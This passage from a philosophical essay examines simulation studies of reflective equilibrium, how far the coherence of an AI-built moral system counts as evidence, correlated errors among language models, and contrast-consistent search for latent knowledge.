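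The step-by-step procedure leads him only to the two states in which he rejects the no-killing principle, and never to the equilibrium in which he accepts it, although that equilibrium scores just as well. He begins by adopting his three judgments as separate principles, because they score 0.909 and the no-killing principle scores 0.818. He then simplifies his theory, first to two principles and then to one, and drops whatever no longer follows. Some of the simplifications tie, so random choices decide whether he ends up with a view about the switch or about the bridge. Convergence within a person has therefore failed, but only mildly, because the two results are compatible.

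These are odd places for a thoughtful person to finish, because he began with views about three cases and now has a view about only one. This happens largely because the measure of systematicity gives the maximum score to any theory with a single principle, however little follows from it. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, acknowledge this measure's shortcomings and discuss several replacements, none of which satisfies all six of their requirements. A measure that gave credit for breadth would probably break the tie in favour of the no-killing principle, which settles all three cases.

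It would not break every tie. Beisbart and colleagues give an example with two principles that contradict each other. Each implies three of the agent's five starting commitments, contradicts a fourth and has no bearing on the fifth. The two cases are symmetrical, so counting principles, implications or lost commitments cannot separate them. This is a precise instance of the ties Haslett described. If the agent reverses one suitable starting commitment, the tie breaks in favour of one principle.

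### Thousands of random starting points

The four-sentence example shows that more than one equilibrium is possible. To measure how often this happens, Freivogel generated 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven sentences, with two random starting points for each set. The sentences have no content, so any pattern in the results comes from the method and not from a particular moral topic. He used the weights from the trolley example, which he had chosen because the procedure often reached full equilibrium with them.

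He also counted only full equilibria. A defender of the method could blame disagreement between second-best states on poor reasoning, but not disagreement between states that neither side can improve on. Of the 26,000 setups, each a set of arguments with one starting point, 13,621 reached at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of these (about 77 per cent) reached only one.

Agents with different starting points agreed much less often. In 2,444 pairs, each agent reached exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of those pairs both agents reached the same one. Freivogel thinks this share, roughly a quarter, is respectable given how randomly he chose the arguments and starting points. But the agents in the other pairs reached different equilibria even though they accepted the same arguments, used the same weights and made no mistakes.

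People can hold different views without contradicting each other, so Freivogel also checked whether one person could consistently accept both agents' commitments. This was true of 7 per cent of the starting pairs and 31 per cent of the pairs of end states. Among pairs that began as incompatible, 27 per cent became compatible. Among pairs that began as compatible, 17 per cent became incompatible. This happened when the only theories that could accommodate both starting points were very unsystematic, so each agent chose a more systematic theory and the two theories conflicted.

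The rise from 7 to 31 per cent supports the method, but it overstates how much closer the agents' views became. Two starting points count as incompatible if either contradicts itself. Random starting points often do and full equilibria never do, so some of the improvement comes from agents removing their own contradictions. An agent can also become compatible with others by giving up opinions, as in the trolley example, where a man with a view only about the switch is compatible with a man with a view only about the bridge. Freivogel used a second measure that compares commitments sentence by sentence and counts silence as half a contradiction. On that measure, the typical similarity between agents rose only slightly.

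Critics have feared that the method might produce as many end states as there are starting points. Freivogel tested this on 30 further sets of arguments by trying every possible starting point. An agent can accept, reject or have no view on each of seven sentences, which gives 3⁷ − 1 = 2,186 possible starting points if we leave out the agent with no views. In each set, a median of 870 starting points reached a full equilibrium, and these led to a median of only 22 different end states.

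But across the starting points in each of the 30 sets, every sentence was accepted by some agents in full equilibrium, and its negation by others. A single starting point led to such a spread in only 8 of 30,879 cases.

The formula makes this hard to avoid. If an agent's only principle is any sentence that does not lead to a contradiction, and she starts by accepting exactly what follows from it, her account, systematicity and faithfulness are all 1. That is a perfect score, so she will never change her mind. The same is true of an agent who starts from the sentence's negation, if that does not lead to a contradiction either. Adding more sentences would not change this.

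The believer in random killing would therefore get a perfect score if he started with only his principle and its consequences, so the score cannot by itself exclude him. Real people start with many other beliefs, and we can infer little from his case about where any of them would finish. Freivogel points out that the model has no place for the independent credibility that Baumberger and Brun require, and adding it might exclude more of the end states.

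Defenders and critics of the method can both find support in these results. Defenders can answer the charge that "anything goes" by pointing out that 870 starting points led to 22 end states. Freivogel suggests that systematicity explains much of the agreement, because it leaves agents with fewer attractive theories to choose from, and he found more compatible end states when he gave systematicity more weight. Critics can reply that 22 end states are a lot for seven sentences, particularly when they include both answers to every question, and that opposed views therefore survived careful reflection.

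The critic has the stronger argument on whether a person may take her own equilibrium as a sign that she is right. Ruling out hundreds of other combinations gives her little support if one that contradicts her on the point at issue has survived. Freivogel doesn't claim otherwise. As a pluralist, he recommends that people report their equilibria together with the starting points, arguments and weights that led to them. His simulated agents stop reflecting because they have no information about each other, but he adds that people who discover a disagreement may have reason to continue, as Scanlon and Tersman argue.

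Random starting points could make disagreement look more common than it is. Most people who argue about aid agree about the child in the pond and about thousands of other things, and Freivogel found that agents who started closer together tended to finish closer together. The small number of sentences may make disagreement look less common than it is. Rechnitzer's work on the precautionary principle involves more than a hundred elements, which would give over 3¹⁰⁰ combinations. Freivogel expects more ties and more end states in topics of that size.

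His percentages may not hold for other versions of the model. Freivogel and Cacean compared four versions with up to nine sentences and many different weights. The results depended so much on the details that they decline to draw any general conclusion about how well the model performs. Even squaring the penalties makes a difference, and they point out that nobody has given a reason for doing it. In the versions without squaring, an agent who gives faithfulness more weight than account keeps all her starting commitments in the best-scoring states.

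### Agents who meet one case at a time

Freivogel's agents have access to every sentence and argument from the start. Philosophers usually have to think up cases as they go, and a new thought experiment can upset a principle that seemed safe. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) model this kind of reflection in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*.

In their model, a case is a row of answers to yes-or-no questions. The model doesn't specify what the questions are about, but suppose there are five about rescue. Is the victim near? Can the rescuer see her? Would saving her take little sacrifice? Is the help sure to work? Is the rescuer the only one who can help? Five questions allow 32 possible cases, and the case of the child in the pond might have five yeses.

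A principle consists of a central case and a *tolerance*, the proportion of answers on which another case may differ from the central case and still fall under the principle. If the pond is the central case and the tolerance is 0.2, a person must help in the pond case and in the five cases that differ from it in one answer. If the tolerance is 0.6, she must also help a child who is far away, out of sight and within reach of other donors, as long as the help is cheap and sure to work. In this example, the dispute between the demanding system and the nearness system is partly about tolerance.

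An agent is in equilibrium when she has accepted or rejected every case and all her judgments match her principle. With n questions, a principle can have any of 2ⁿ central cases and any of n − 1 tolerances that do not make it trivial, so there are (n − 1)·2ⁿ non-trivial equilibria. Five questions give 4 × 32 = 128. If all of these were equally likely, two agents would reach the same one by chance less than one per cent of the time.

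Some cases come with an intuition that the agent should accept or reject them. She takes the cases one by one and sorts each according to her principle, unless it conflicts with an intuition. When it does, she can change the central case, change the tolerance, suppress the intuition or postpone the case. Any change to her principle must be small and must not disturb any case that she has already sorted. She eventually sorts a postponed case without the intuition. These rules ensure that every agent reaches equilibrium.

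Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran the model with groups of ten agents who worked alone. They report results for agents who usually change the central case, those who usually change the tolerance, and those who choose among the four options at random. When the ten agents started with different principles, they reached nearly ten different equilibria on average.

Agents who all started with the same principle ended up closer together but still diverged, and they diverged more when more of the cases came with intuitions. Each conflict between an intuition and the principle gives agents another chance to respond differently, and each response limits their later options. Agents who usually responded by changing the tolerance stayed closest together, partly because they had only four tolerances to choose from. But some of them made their principles so strict that they accepted no cases, not even the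 central one.

To keep the number of equilibria low, the ten agents had to share a starting principle, a way of resolving conflicts, a ranking of the questions by importance, the proportion of cases with intuitions and the order in which they met the cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think it very unlikely that real people would share so much. They also tried making the intuitions more orderly, so that a case could seem acceptable only if it had a certain feature. This helped keep the number low when at most about a tenth of the cases came with intuitions, but made no noticeable difference above that.

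The crossword comparison suggests that additional intuitions should have the opposite effect. Much of the divergence probably comes from the rule that agents never reopen a case. An agent may sort a case under a principle that she later gives up, and every later principle then has to fit her verdict on that case. Someone who could reopen the case might change that verdict. For example, the woman who reviewed her monthly expenses before hearing about the overseas child can reconsider those expenses.

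Baumgaertner and Lassiter defend their simplifications by arguing that they make the method's task easier, so real people should find agreement even harder than the simulated agents do. The ban on reopening cases does make it easier for each agent to reach an equilibrium. But the argument is less convincing about agents reaching the *same* equilibrium, since those who can't correct early choices may stay apart for that reason. Baumgaertner and Lassiter acknowledge a trade-off of this kind, in which guaranteeing that each agent settles somewhere makes it harder for all of them to settle in the same place.

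They also warn against ranking their model against the earlier one, because the two represent different kinds of reflection. Yet agents disagree in both. In Freivogel's simulations they can reverse any commitment and consider every alternative, so an inability to reconsider cannot explain why three quarters of his pairs ended up with different positions. Neither model lets agents hold one judgment more firmly than another, or apply filters like Rawls's, which might remove some of the disagreement before the adjustment begins.

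Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that agents who told each other their principles would reach a shared equilibrium much more quickly. They compare this with the law, where judges try to keep their rulings consistent with earlier ones. But precedent produces agreement whichever way the first judge rules. If ten simulated agents agreed because nine of them had copied the first, their agreement would be no better evidence than the first agent's opinion.

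### What a stronger search would change

A capable AI could search for equilibria far more thoroughly than a person can, though the small examples leave little room for improvement. When Beisbart and colleagues tried 500 random starting points on a topic with seven sentences, the step-by-step procedure ended in a best-scoring state 95 per cent of the time. But the procedure has to examine every possible theory or every possible set of commitments at each step, which soon becomes impossible as the number of sentences grows. Freivogel and Cacean also tested agents that change one sentence at a time, as people might, and these agents found the best states less often when there were more sentences.

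A realistic moral system has far more than nine sentences, so an AI might show two people who disagree that each stopped too early and that both have the same best state.

But Freivogel counted 1,796 pairs in which each agent reached a single full equilibrium and the two equilibria differed. Searching harder would not have led any of these agents to a better-scoring state, because by definition no state scores higher than a full equilibrium.

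A stronger search might even find more equilibria. The man who thought pushing was permissible could reach only two of his four tied equilibria by the step-by-step procedure. An exhaustive search would find all four, including the one in which he accepts the no-killing principle and reverses his judgments about the switch and the bridge. He would then know that the opposite view fits his starting point equally well. Such cases may be common, since Freivogel and Cacean found that the procedure often cannot reach all the best-scoring states.

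A better search cannot remove the influence of the starting point as long as faithfulness is part of the score. Giving faithfulness a weight of zero would mean that everyone was maximizing the same thing, but it would also create many ties. Any sentence that does not lead to a contradiction would get a perfect score as a person's only principle, provided that she accepted everything that followed from it and nothing else. In the trolley example, the four sentences and their four negations would all tie for first place, whatever anyone believed at the start. A measure of systematicity that rewarded breadth would reduce the number of ties, but the winning principle would then depend on how someone chose to measure breadth.

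## How much a coherent system proves when a machine can build its rival

Suppose an AI has finished both the demanding system and the nearness system, and hostile experts can find no contradiction in either. A woman who accepts the demanding system has always thought that its coherence counts in its favour. Whether she can keep thinking this depends on how she believed coherence supported the system.

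### A requirement, a sufficient ground or a piece of evidence

She may have treated coherence as a *requirement*. Baumberger and Brun do this by making agreement among a person's commitments, theory and background theories only one of their conditions for a reflective equilibrium. The requirement still stands when a rival system also meets it. If an employer requires a driving licence and two applicants have one, the rule still makes sense, but the employer has to choose between them on other grounds.

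Or she may have thought coherence *sufficient* to justify the beliefs in a system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes the standard difficulty with this view, the alternative systems objection. If coherence were enough, the beliefs in each of two equally coherent but incompatible systems would be justified for anyone who held them, and coherence would then be no sign of truth. Most influential coherence theorists have responded by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience. Beliefs that could play this role are harder to find in ethics. Until now the alternative systems have mostly been hypothetical, but an AI could produce ones that people can read and be tempted by.

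The most modest view is that coherence is *evidence*. The woman may think the demanding system is somewhat more likely to be true because someone managed to make it coherent. How much more likely depends on how hard it would have been to make the system coherent if it were false.

### When success in systematizing is evidence

Suppose that a philosopher who tries to systematize a moral view succeeds with probability 0.6 if the view is true and 0.2 if it is false. A true view might be easier to systematize because truths never contradict each other, while a false principle eventually conflicts with a true judgment that the philosopher is reluctant to give up. The *likelihood ratio* of her success is 0.6/0.2, or 3. Someone who gave the view a probability of 0.5 (odds of 1 to 1) before she succeeded should now give it a probability of 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1).

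Now suppose that a machine succeeds with probability 0.98 if the view is true and 0.95 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is about 1.03, so its success raises the probability that the view is true from 0.5 to about 0.51. Even if the machine's system is better than the philosopher's in every way that critics can detect, its coherence is much weaker evidence, because the machine would succeed almost as often if the view were false.

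The machine's failures are more informative. It fails with probability 0.02 if the view is true and 0.05 if it is false, so a failure lowers the probability that the view is true from 0.5 to about 0.29. The philosopher's failure would lower it only to 0.33. A strong systematizer rarely fails, but anyone who hears only about its successes misses most of the evidence it could provide.

These calculations assume that we know how often the machine succeeds with false views. We can estimate this roughly without knowing which moral views are true. Suppose someone gives the machine twenty sets of starting judgments, it makes nineteen of them coherent, and each of the resulting systems contradicts all the others. At most one of the nineteen is true, so the machine has succeeded with at least eighteen false ones. Its success rate with false views is then at least 18 out of 19, or about 0.95. Its success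 rate with true views cannot exceed 1, so the likelihood ratio is at most about 1.06. Twenty trials is a small sample, and a relativist would deny that at most one of the systems is true. For everyone else, the estimate limits how much the machine's success can prove.

If the same machine then builds the rival system, the small gain disappears. Assume for simplicity that exactly one of the two systems is true, and that the attempts do not otherwise affect each other. The second success favours the rival by exactly as much as the first favoured the original, so the probability that the original is true returns to 0.5. The same would happen if two equally skilled philosophers succeeded with opposed views. But when one philosopher succeeds, nobody knows whether her opponent will, whereas a user of the machine can be almost certain, before asking, that it can build the rival.

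### Agreement among witnesses

The woman could object that this treats the whole system as a single result. She is impressed that dozens of separate judgments, about rescue, promises and inheritance, all support the same few principles.

C. I. Lewis defended the force of such agreement in 1946 by comparing it to testimony. When several witnesses, none of them very trustworthy, independently tell the same story, their agreement would be a remarkable accident if the story were false, because each could have told so many different false stories. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.1 and each witness's report has a likelihood ratio of 3. One report raises the probability to 0.25. Two independent reports have a combined ratio of 9, which raises the odds from 1:9 to 9:9 and the probability to 0.5.

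If the second witness only repeats what the first one said, he would have made the same report whether or not the claim was true, so his report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 0.25. According to Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, Alvin Goldman showed by similar reasoning that witnesses who copy others have no effect on the probability of what they report. Olsson adds that a slight influence between witnesses reduces the effect of agreement without eliminating it. Suppose each witness would make the report with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, but half the time the second witness copies the first. His report then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.6, and the two reports together give a probability of about 0.31.

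Lewis thought that the witnesses also needed some individual credibility. Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* quotes Lewis's remark that the coherence of a novel "can never have the slightest weight" towards crediting it as fact. Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that independence was enough. He argued that if witnesses really are independent, only their telling the truth can explain sufficient agreement among them, even if they are habitual liars.

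In the usual probabilistic version of the question, Lewis was right. Olsson counts two reports as independent if each depends directly only on the fact it reports, so that once we know the fact, one report gives no further information about the other. The likelihood ratios of independent reports multiply. A witness with no credibility has a ratio of 1, and multiplying 1s always gives 1, so agreement among such witnesses is no evidence. Olsson also points out that coherence is useless when every report is certain to be true. Michael Huemer, who published an early version of the proof, later doubted that it represents independence correctly. Under his alternative conditions, agreement among individually worthless reports can count for something, but it doesn't have to.

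Roche, drawing on Olsson and Tomoji Shogenji, explains why the result feels wrong. If twenty witnesses independently accuse Smith, one of ten equally likely suspects, but have no individual credibility, the probability that Smith is guilty remains 0.1. Roche argues that this is hard to believe because we imagine witnesses who are as likely to be truth-tellers as liars, and such witnesses do have some credibility. A liar has nine innocent people to choose from and will rarely pick Smith by chance, so even one accusation raises the probability to 0.5. To have no credibility, a witness would have to be nine times more likely to be a liar than a truth-teller. Roche thinks it unfair to test coherentism under such bad conditions, and would start from ignorance about whether a person's ways of forming beliefs are reliable.

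This defence does less for moral judgments, because many of them answer yes-or-no questions. If the question is whether distance matters, there is only one way to be wrong. Testimony from a witness who is as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and agreement among a thousand such witnesses is no evidence that they are right. Anyone who treats agreement among moral judgments as evidence therefore needs some reason to think the judgments are right more often than wrong, which is close to what Brandt asked for.

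### Whether an AI's judgments are independent

In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann describe a murder inquiry with three sources. One reports that the murderer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The story is coherent, but its coherence could be worthless for either of two reasons. The sources may have agreed on the story beforehand, or all three may have seen only the jacket, and two may have guessed the rest and reported their guesses as facts.

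An AI that derives thousands of verdicts from a principle about nearness is doing something close to the second possibility. Its verdicts are guesses based on the principle, just as the kitchen knife was a guess based on the jacket.

The AI may also have given its verdicts one by one before it looked for any principle. Those verdicts did not come from the principle, but they came from one model with one history of training, and that may be more like witnesses who have met beforehand. Researchers have measured how often language models make the same mistakes on questions with known answers:

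- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which small models estimated quantities. The errors in separate answers from the same model had correlations between 0.73 and 0.91, and those from different models had correlations between 0.37 and 0.60.
- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined ten models that judged which of two answers was better. Their shared errors reduced them to the equivalent of about 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. Two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training still had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39.
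- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at questions that two models both got wrong. On one collection of tests they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, and more accurate models shared more of their errors.

By a standard formula, n sources whose errors have an average correlation of r are equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent sources. Ten answers from one model are equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers if their errors have a correlation of 0.9, and answers from ten different models are equivalent to about 2.2 if the correlation is 0.4.

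Nobody can run the same test on moral judgments, because there is no answer key. The correlations might be lower there, but there is no obvious reason they would be, since the models learn ethics from the same text they learn everything else from. Human judges are not independent either. Ten members of one congregation who agree about charity have probably heard the same sermons. But they have also lived different lives, and some may have reached that view after caring for a sick parent or running out of money.

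There is less room for doubt when the user supplies the starting point. Whether she tells the AI to begin from the claim that ordinary spending is permissible or from the claim that distance is morally irrelevant, it will find judgments that support that claim. The AI then resembles a witness who copies the user's testimony. She would have received mutually supporting judgments whatever the truth about aid, so their coherence has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is almost no evidence for her starting point.

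### Explanations that make a story more coherent

AI also makes it more important to consider how coherence relates to truth. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that making a set of beliefs more coherent often makes the set less likely to be true. *On Behalf of the Coherentist* (Merricks 1995) quotes their example in full. A detective has good evidence that a Mr Dunnit committed a murder. Several witnesses report seeing him do it, but another credible witness reports seeing him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin. Her beliefs now fit together much better, but she also has one more belief that could be wrong.

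Merricks replies that it matters whether each belief is likely to be true, not whether the whole set is free of error. The belief that Dunnit is guilty becomes more probable once there is a twin to explain the alibi, and none of the detective's other beliefs becomes less probable. Olsson instead objects that Klein and Warfield compare the probabilities of the two sets without taking into account that someone believes or has reported their contents. Once we include that information, a larger and more coherent set can be more probable than a smaller one.

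Both replies depend on the detective in Klein and Warfield's story having found *evidence* of the twin. If she had invented him to save her case, the story would be just as coherent, but Dunnit's guilt would be no more likely. A strong systematizer can likewise invent a clause whenever it needs one. It can give the nearness system one clause for the man with the button and another for donation pages. Each clause makes the system more coherent, but makes it more probable only if there is some reason to believe the clause besides the problem it solves.

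Ranking systems by how much their coherence supports them also faces a mathematical obstacle. In *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, Bovens and Hartmann ask whether more coherent information always deserves more belief, all else being equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on coherentism explains that they show no measure of coherence can guarantee this, because which of two sets of information is more probable may depend on how reliable the sources are.

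A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two systems each contain three judgments, and each has a prior probability of 0.1 of being wholly true. In the first system, the probability that exactly one judgment is false is 0.1, that exactly two are false is 0.7, and that all three are false is 0.1. In the second, these probabilities are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5. Each judgment has an independent report in its favour with a likelihood ratio of L. The formula that Bovens and Hartmann derive gives the probability that a system is wholly true as

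a₀ / (a₀ + a₁/L + a₂/L² + a₃/L³),

where a₀ is the prior probability that no judgment in it is false, a₁ that exactly one is, and so on. If L is 10, the first system has a probability of 0.85 and the second 0.76. If L is 1.25, the second is slightly ahead, at 0.152 to 0.147. They change places when L is 2.

Two people who agree on every probability in both systems could still disagree about which system gains more from its coherence, because one trusts moral intuitions more than the other does. Bovens and Hartmann therefore offer only a partial ranking, which places one set above another only when it does better at every level of reliability. The worry about AI assumes that two opposed systems can be equally coherent, and this result suggests that for some pairs there may be no fact about whether they are.

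### Comparing the costs of two systems

Even when two systems pass every test for coherence, one may take more information to state than the other. Description length measures that information in bits. Suppose there are fifty cases, each with a yes-or-no verdict, and every principle takes 20 bits to state. An exception has to name the case in which the principles give the wrong verdict, and naming one case out of fifty takes log₂ 50 bits, or about 5.6.

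Suppose that an AI starts from one set of judgments about the fifty cases and finds three principles that account for all but four of them. This short system costs 60 bits for the principles and 23 for the exceptions, 83 in all. From the rival set of judgments, the AI finds eight principles that account for everything, at a cost of 160 bits. It would be unfair to declare the short system the winner on these figures, because each system has so far faced only the judgments it grew out of. We also need to know what each costs when judged from the other side's starting point:

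| Judgments that the systems have to match | Short system | Long system |
|---|---|---|
| The first starting point | 83 bits (4 exceptions) | at least 205 bits (8 or more exceptions) |
| The rival starting point, if the short system misses 12 of its judgments | 128 bits | 160 bits |
| The rival starting point, if the short system misses 20 of its judgments | 173 bits | 160 bits |

The short system differs from the first set of judgments in 4 cases and from the rival set in at least 12, so the two sets differ in at least 8. The long system matches the rival set exactly, so it must have at least 8 exceptions in the first row.

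If the short system misses only 12 of the rival judgments, it is simpler from both starting points, even counting its misses. The person on the rival side then has a reason to take it seriously without adopting her opponent's judgments, because it gives a simpler account of her own. If the short system misses 20, each system is simpler from its own starting point, and comparing their simplicity does not settle the dispute.

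The favourable result is fragile. Listing the fifty verdicts as yeses and noes takes 50 bits, fewer than either system, so with so few cases neither is useful as a summary. With 200 cases and the same rates of error, both systems improve on the bare list, which takes 200 bits. From their own starting points, the short system takes about 182 bits and the long one about 160. But the short system now misses 48 of the rival's judgments and takes about 427 bits from that side. The number of exceptions grows with the number of cases, while the number of principles need not, so with many cases each system will usually take fewer bits from its own side.

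The result also depends on how we encode the exceptions. Listing twenty of them one at a time uses extra bits to record their order, which does not matter. Giving the number of exceptions and then identifying which set of that size they form is more efficient. In the last row of the table, this shortens the short system's description from 173 bits to about 111, while the long system's grows to about 166 because it must now include the fact that there are no exceptions. The short system now has the shorter description from both sides, although neither system has changed.

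Nelson Goodman made a more general point about language in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. He introduced the word "grue" for things that are either examined before a certain date and green, or not examined before then and blue. "All emeralds are grue" is as short as "all emeralds are green" and fits every emerald examined so far, but it predicts that emeralds first examined after the date will be blue. "Grue" looks like an artificial compound to English speakers, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen" would need to mention a date to define "green".

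The same trick works for aid. Imagine a language with a single common word for everyone you can help face to face, or with a device in front of you, but not through a charity. In that language the nearness principle is as short as the demanding one, because the word's definition contains the awkward clauses. We could count the length of the definition too, but we would have to write it in some language. For general-purpose languages, mathematicians can show that changing the language changes any description length by no more than a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translation manual. That limit is too loose to help with a difference of 45 bits, though it is reassuring about differences of millions.

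Which moral system comes out as most coherent can depend on the vocabulary used to state it. This problem is easier to handle because people who disagree about ethics mostly speak the same language. They can agree to use ordinary words and to count the definition of any new term against the system that needs it. An AI could also check whether the same system comes out as most coherent in several reasonable vocabularies.

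*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains when a short description is a good guide to the truth. The paper studies how language models can become more accurate by making their own answers more coherent. It measures the coherence of a set of answers by the probability the model assigns to the whole set, so a more coherent set has a shorter description. This amounts to choosing a language that gives short descriptions to whatever the model already treats as probable. The paper proves a guarantee about accuracy on new questions, which is strongest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers.

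For many factual questions, a model trained on a vast amount of text may meet that condition quite well. But in ethics it would have learned which moral views people express and in what combinations, and common views are not always correct. A model trained on the writings of a slave-owning society would give the doctrine of natural slavery a short description. The guarantee also concerns learners who have at least some correct answers to check against. As the number of these answers grows, the penalty for a long description shrinks, and evidence gradually outweighs the learner's initial expectations. Moral philosophers don't have even ten answers that all sides accept as correct on the question in dispute.

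### Three responses

An AI that can build coherent rivals changes how much a moral view's coherence counts as evidence for it, even though such rivals were always possible. The strength of that evidence depends on how surprising it would be for someone to make the view coherent if it were false, and that depends on who was trying. Similarly, a proof that every crate can be lifted by something would not tell us what to infer when a child lifts one. The AI changes nothing about whether coherence is a sufficient ground for accepting a view, because the alternative systems objection is much older than language models and a careful philosopher had already allowed for it.

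A second response is to stop giving coherence any weight. That is roughly right for the hypothetical machine's successes, but ignoring coherence everywhere would mean learning nothing from the machine's failures or from the successes of less capable thinkers, which are more informative than the machine's. The weight we give a system's coherence should depend on how the system was produced, including how many attempts the AI made and whether anyone has hidden the failures.

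The remaining response is to judge a system by its drawbacks relative to its rivals and its performance on new cases, rather than by its coherence. Comparing drawbacks has the limits just described. New cases are a better test because an AI can add a clause for every awkward case it knows about, but not for one it hasn't seen. Suppose that systems which fit the known cases also fit a set of new ones with probability 0.7 if they are true and 0.4 if they are false. These numbers are invented too, but with them, success on the new cases raises the probability that a system is true from 0.5 to about 0.64, a much larger increase than the machine's original success produced.

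In ethics it is hard to decide what counts as getting a new case right. If each system only has to predict its own supporters' judgments, both may do well, and we learn that each has captured an outlook, much as Rawls's grammar captures a speaker's sense of what is well formed. Cases on which the two sides agree are more useful. Suppose people from both sides agree, before seeing either system, that a surgeon guiding an operation abroad by video link must not hang up to go to dinner. A nearness system that already had a principle about finishing what one has undertaken would get this right. One without such a principle would have to add it afterwards, which would make it another 20 bits longer. A run of such cases could favour one side without our assuming its view of distance. It would still be evidence about the truth only if the shared judgments are more likely to be right than wrong.

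Giving less weight to coherence and more to revision and prediction seems the best of the three responses, mainly because it makes clear what to do next. It will not always settle which system to prefer. Each system may require fewer revisions from people who already accept its starting point, and both may predict the agreed cases equally well. In that case, neither test gives anyone a reason to change sides.

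### Whether a rival undercuts a person's own equilibrium

Philosophers distinguish two ways new information can count against a belief. It can *rebut* the belief by supporting the opposite, or *undercut* it by showing that the reasons for it are weaker than they seemed. If a wall looks red and you learn that a red lamp is shining on it, you lose most of your reason for thinking the wall is red, even though you haven't learned that it is some other colour.

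A rival moral system is very weak evidence against another if a strong machine built it. Suppose the woman worked out the demanding system herself, and this raised its probability from 0.5 to 0.75, as in the philosopher's case. The machine then builds the nearness system. The probability that it would succeed was 0.95 if her system is true and 0.98 if the nearness system is true, so the probability of hers falls only from 0.75 to about 0.744. If she already knew what the machine could do, she did not need to see it build the nearness system.

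The rival may undercut her belief, however, if it changes her estimate of how hard it is to make a false view coherent. Her figure of 0.2 for success with false views was a guess. Perhaps she based it on how few philosophers had worked out a nearness system, when in fact few had tried. If she finds the machine's system short and natural, and thinks any competent person could have come up with it, she should raise the figure. At 0.5, her own success has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, and the probability of her system falls to about 0.55. If instead the machine's system has three hundred clauses that no human would have found, she learns little from it about how strongly her own success supports her system.

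How much confidence she should lose depends on how much of it came from coherence. If she was 90 per cent sure of the demanding principle before she systematized anything, her success would have raised that to about 96 per cent, and losing all of that evidence would return her to 90. Someone who began at 50 per cent and reached 75 on the same evidence would return to 50. The rival gives neither of them a reason to go below the starting figure. It leaves open whether that figure was reasonable, and White's pill and Schoenfield's reply to it bear on that question.

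People who build their systems with an AI's help are in a worse position. If a man brings his judgment about restaurant meals to an AI and leaves with a finished nearness system, he was almost certain to get a coherent system whether or not it was true, so its coherence should have added almost nothing to his confidence in the first place. He may feel more confident anyway, because a coherent system is just as satisfying when someone else has put it together, and he may well remember the reasoning as his own.

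### Reporting results from opposed starting points

Freivogel's advice to report an equilibrium together with its starting point, arguments and weights is a good beginning, but a reader who sees one impressive system also needs to know what else the AI could have produced. Anyone who uses an AI to systematize moral judgments could proceed as follows:

1. Before the AI does anything, write down both sets of starting judgments, who holds them and how firmly. Fix the list of cases, the vocabulary, the cost of a principle and the way of recording exceptions. Set some cases aside, and have people on both sides judge them without seeing any system.
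2. Run the same AI from both starting points, several times each, with the same amount of computation and the same permission to abandon the judgments it started from. Keep every result, including the failures and the runs in which it changed sides.
3. Run it also from a number of starting points that nobody holds and that lead to incompatible systems. The share that it manages to make coherent gives a ceiling on how much its success can prove.
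4. For each system, list the principles, the exceptions and the starting judgments that it gives up, with the explanation offered for each. Mark the verdicts that only follow from the principles, so that nobody counts them as support.
5. Give the cost of every system from both starting points, and repeat the calculation with at least one other vocabulary and one other way of recording exceptions.
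6. Report how each system does on the cases set aside, separating those on which the two sides agreed from those on which they did not.

A report on aid might then read: "The AI made 19 of 20 starting points that nobody holds coherent, so the coherence of these two systems is very weak evidence for either. The demanding system is more economical from both starting points in ordinary English, but not if the vocabulary includes a word for people within reach. On the 14 new cases where both sides agreed, the demanding system gave the agreed verdict in 9 and the nearness system did so in 12." A reader who trusts shared judgments about cases might lean towards the nearness system, while one who cares more about economy might lean towards the demanding system, and each would know which part of the report to argue about.

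## Tests of machine coherence on questions with known answers

Nobody can check a moral system against known answers, but researchers can check a language model's answers about arithmetic or film reviews. Since 2022, several teams have selected a model's answers by how well they fit together, without using the correct answers, and then checked whether the selected answers were correct. Sometimes they were. In other tests, they reflected a fictional character's opinions, or a statement's political leaning rather than its truth.

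### Consistency between yes and no

A language model that learns to imitate people will repeat their misconceptions, even if it has also learned the information needed to correct them. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) therefore examined models' *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally while processing text, instead of what the models wrote.

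Their method, contrast-consistent search, writes out each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". It records the model's activations for both versions and subtracts the average for each kind, so that the words "Yes" and "No" themselves do not stand out. It then fits a simple formula, called a *probe*, that turns the activations into a probability that the text is true. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" version and p⁻ the probability for the "No" version, the probe incurs two penalties:

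- *consistency*, [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]², which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1;
- *confidence*, min(p⁺, p⁻)², which is zero when one of the probabilities is zero.

Without the second penalty, a probe could give every text a probability of 0.5. The method searches for the probe with the lowest total penalty over all the questions.

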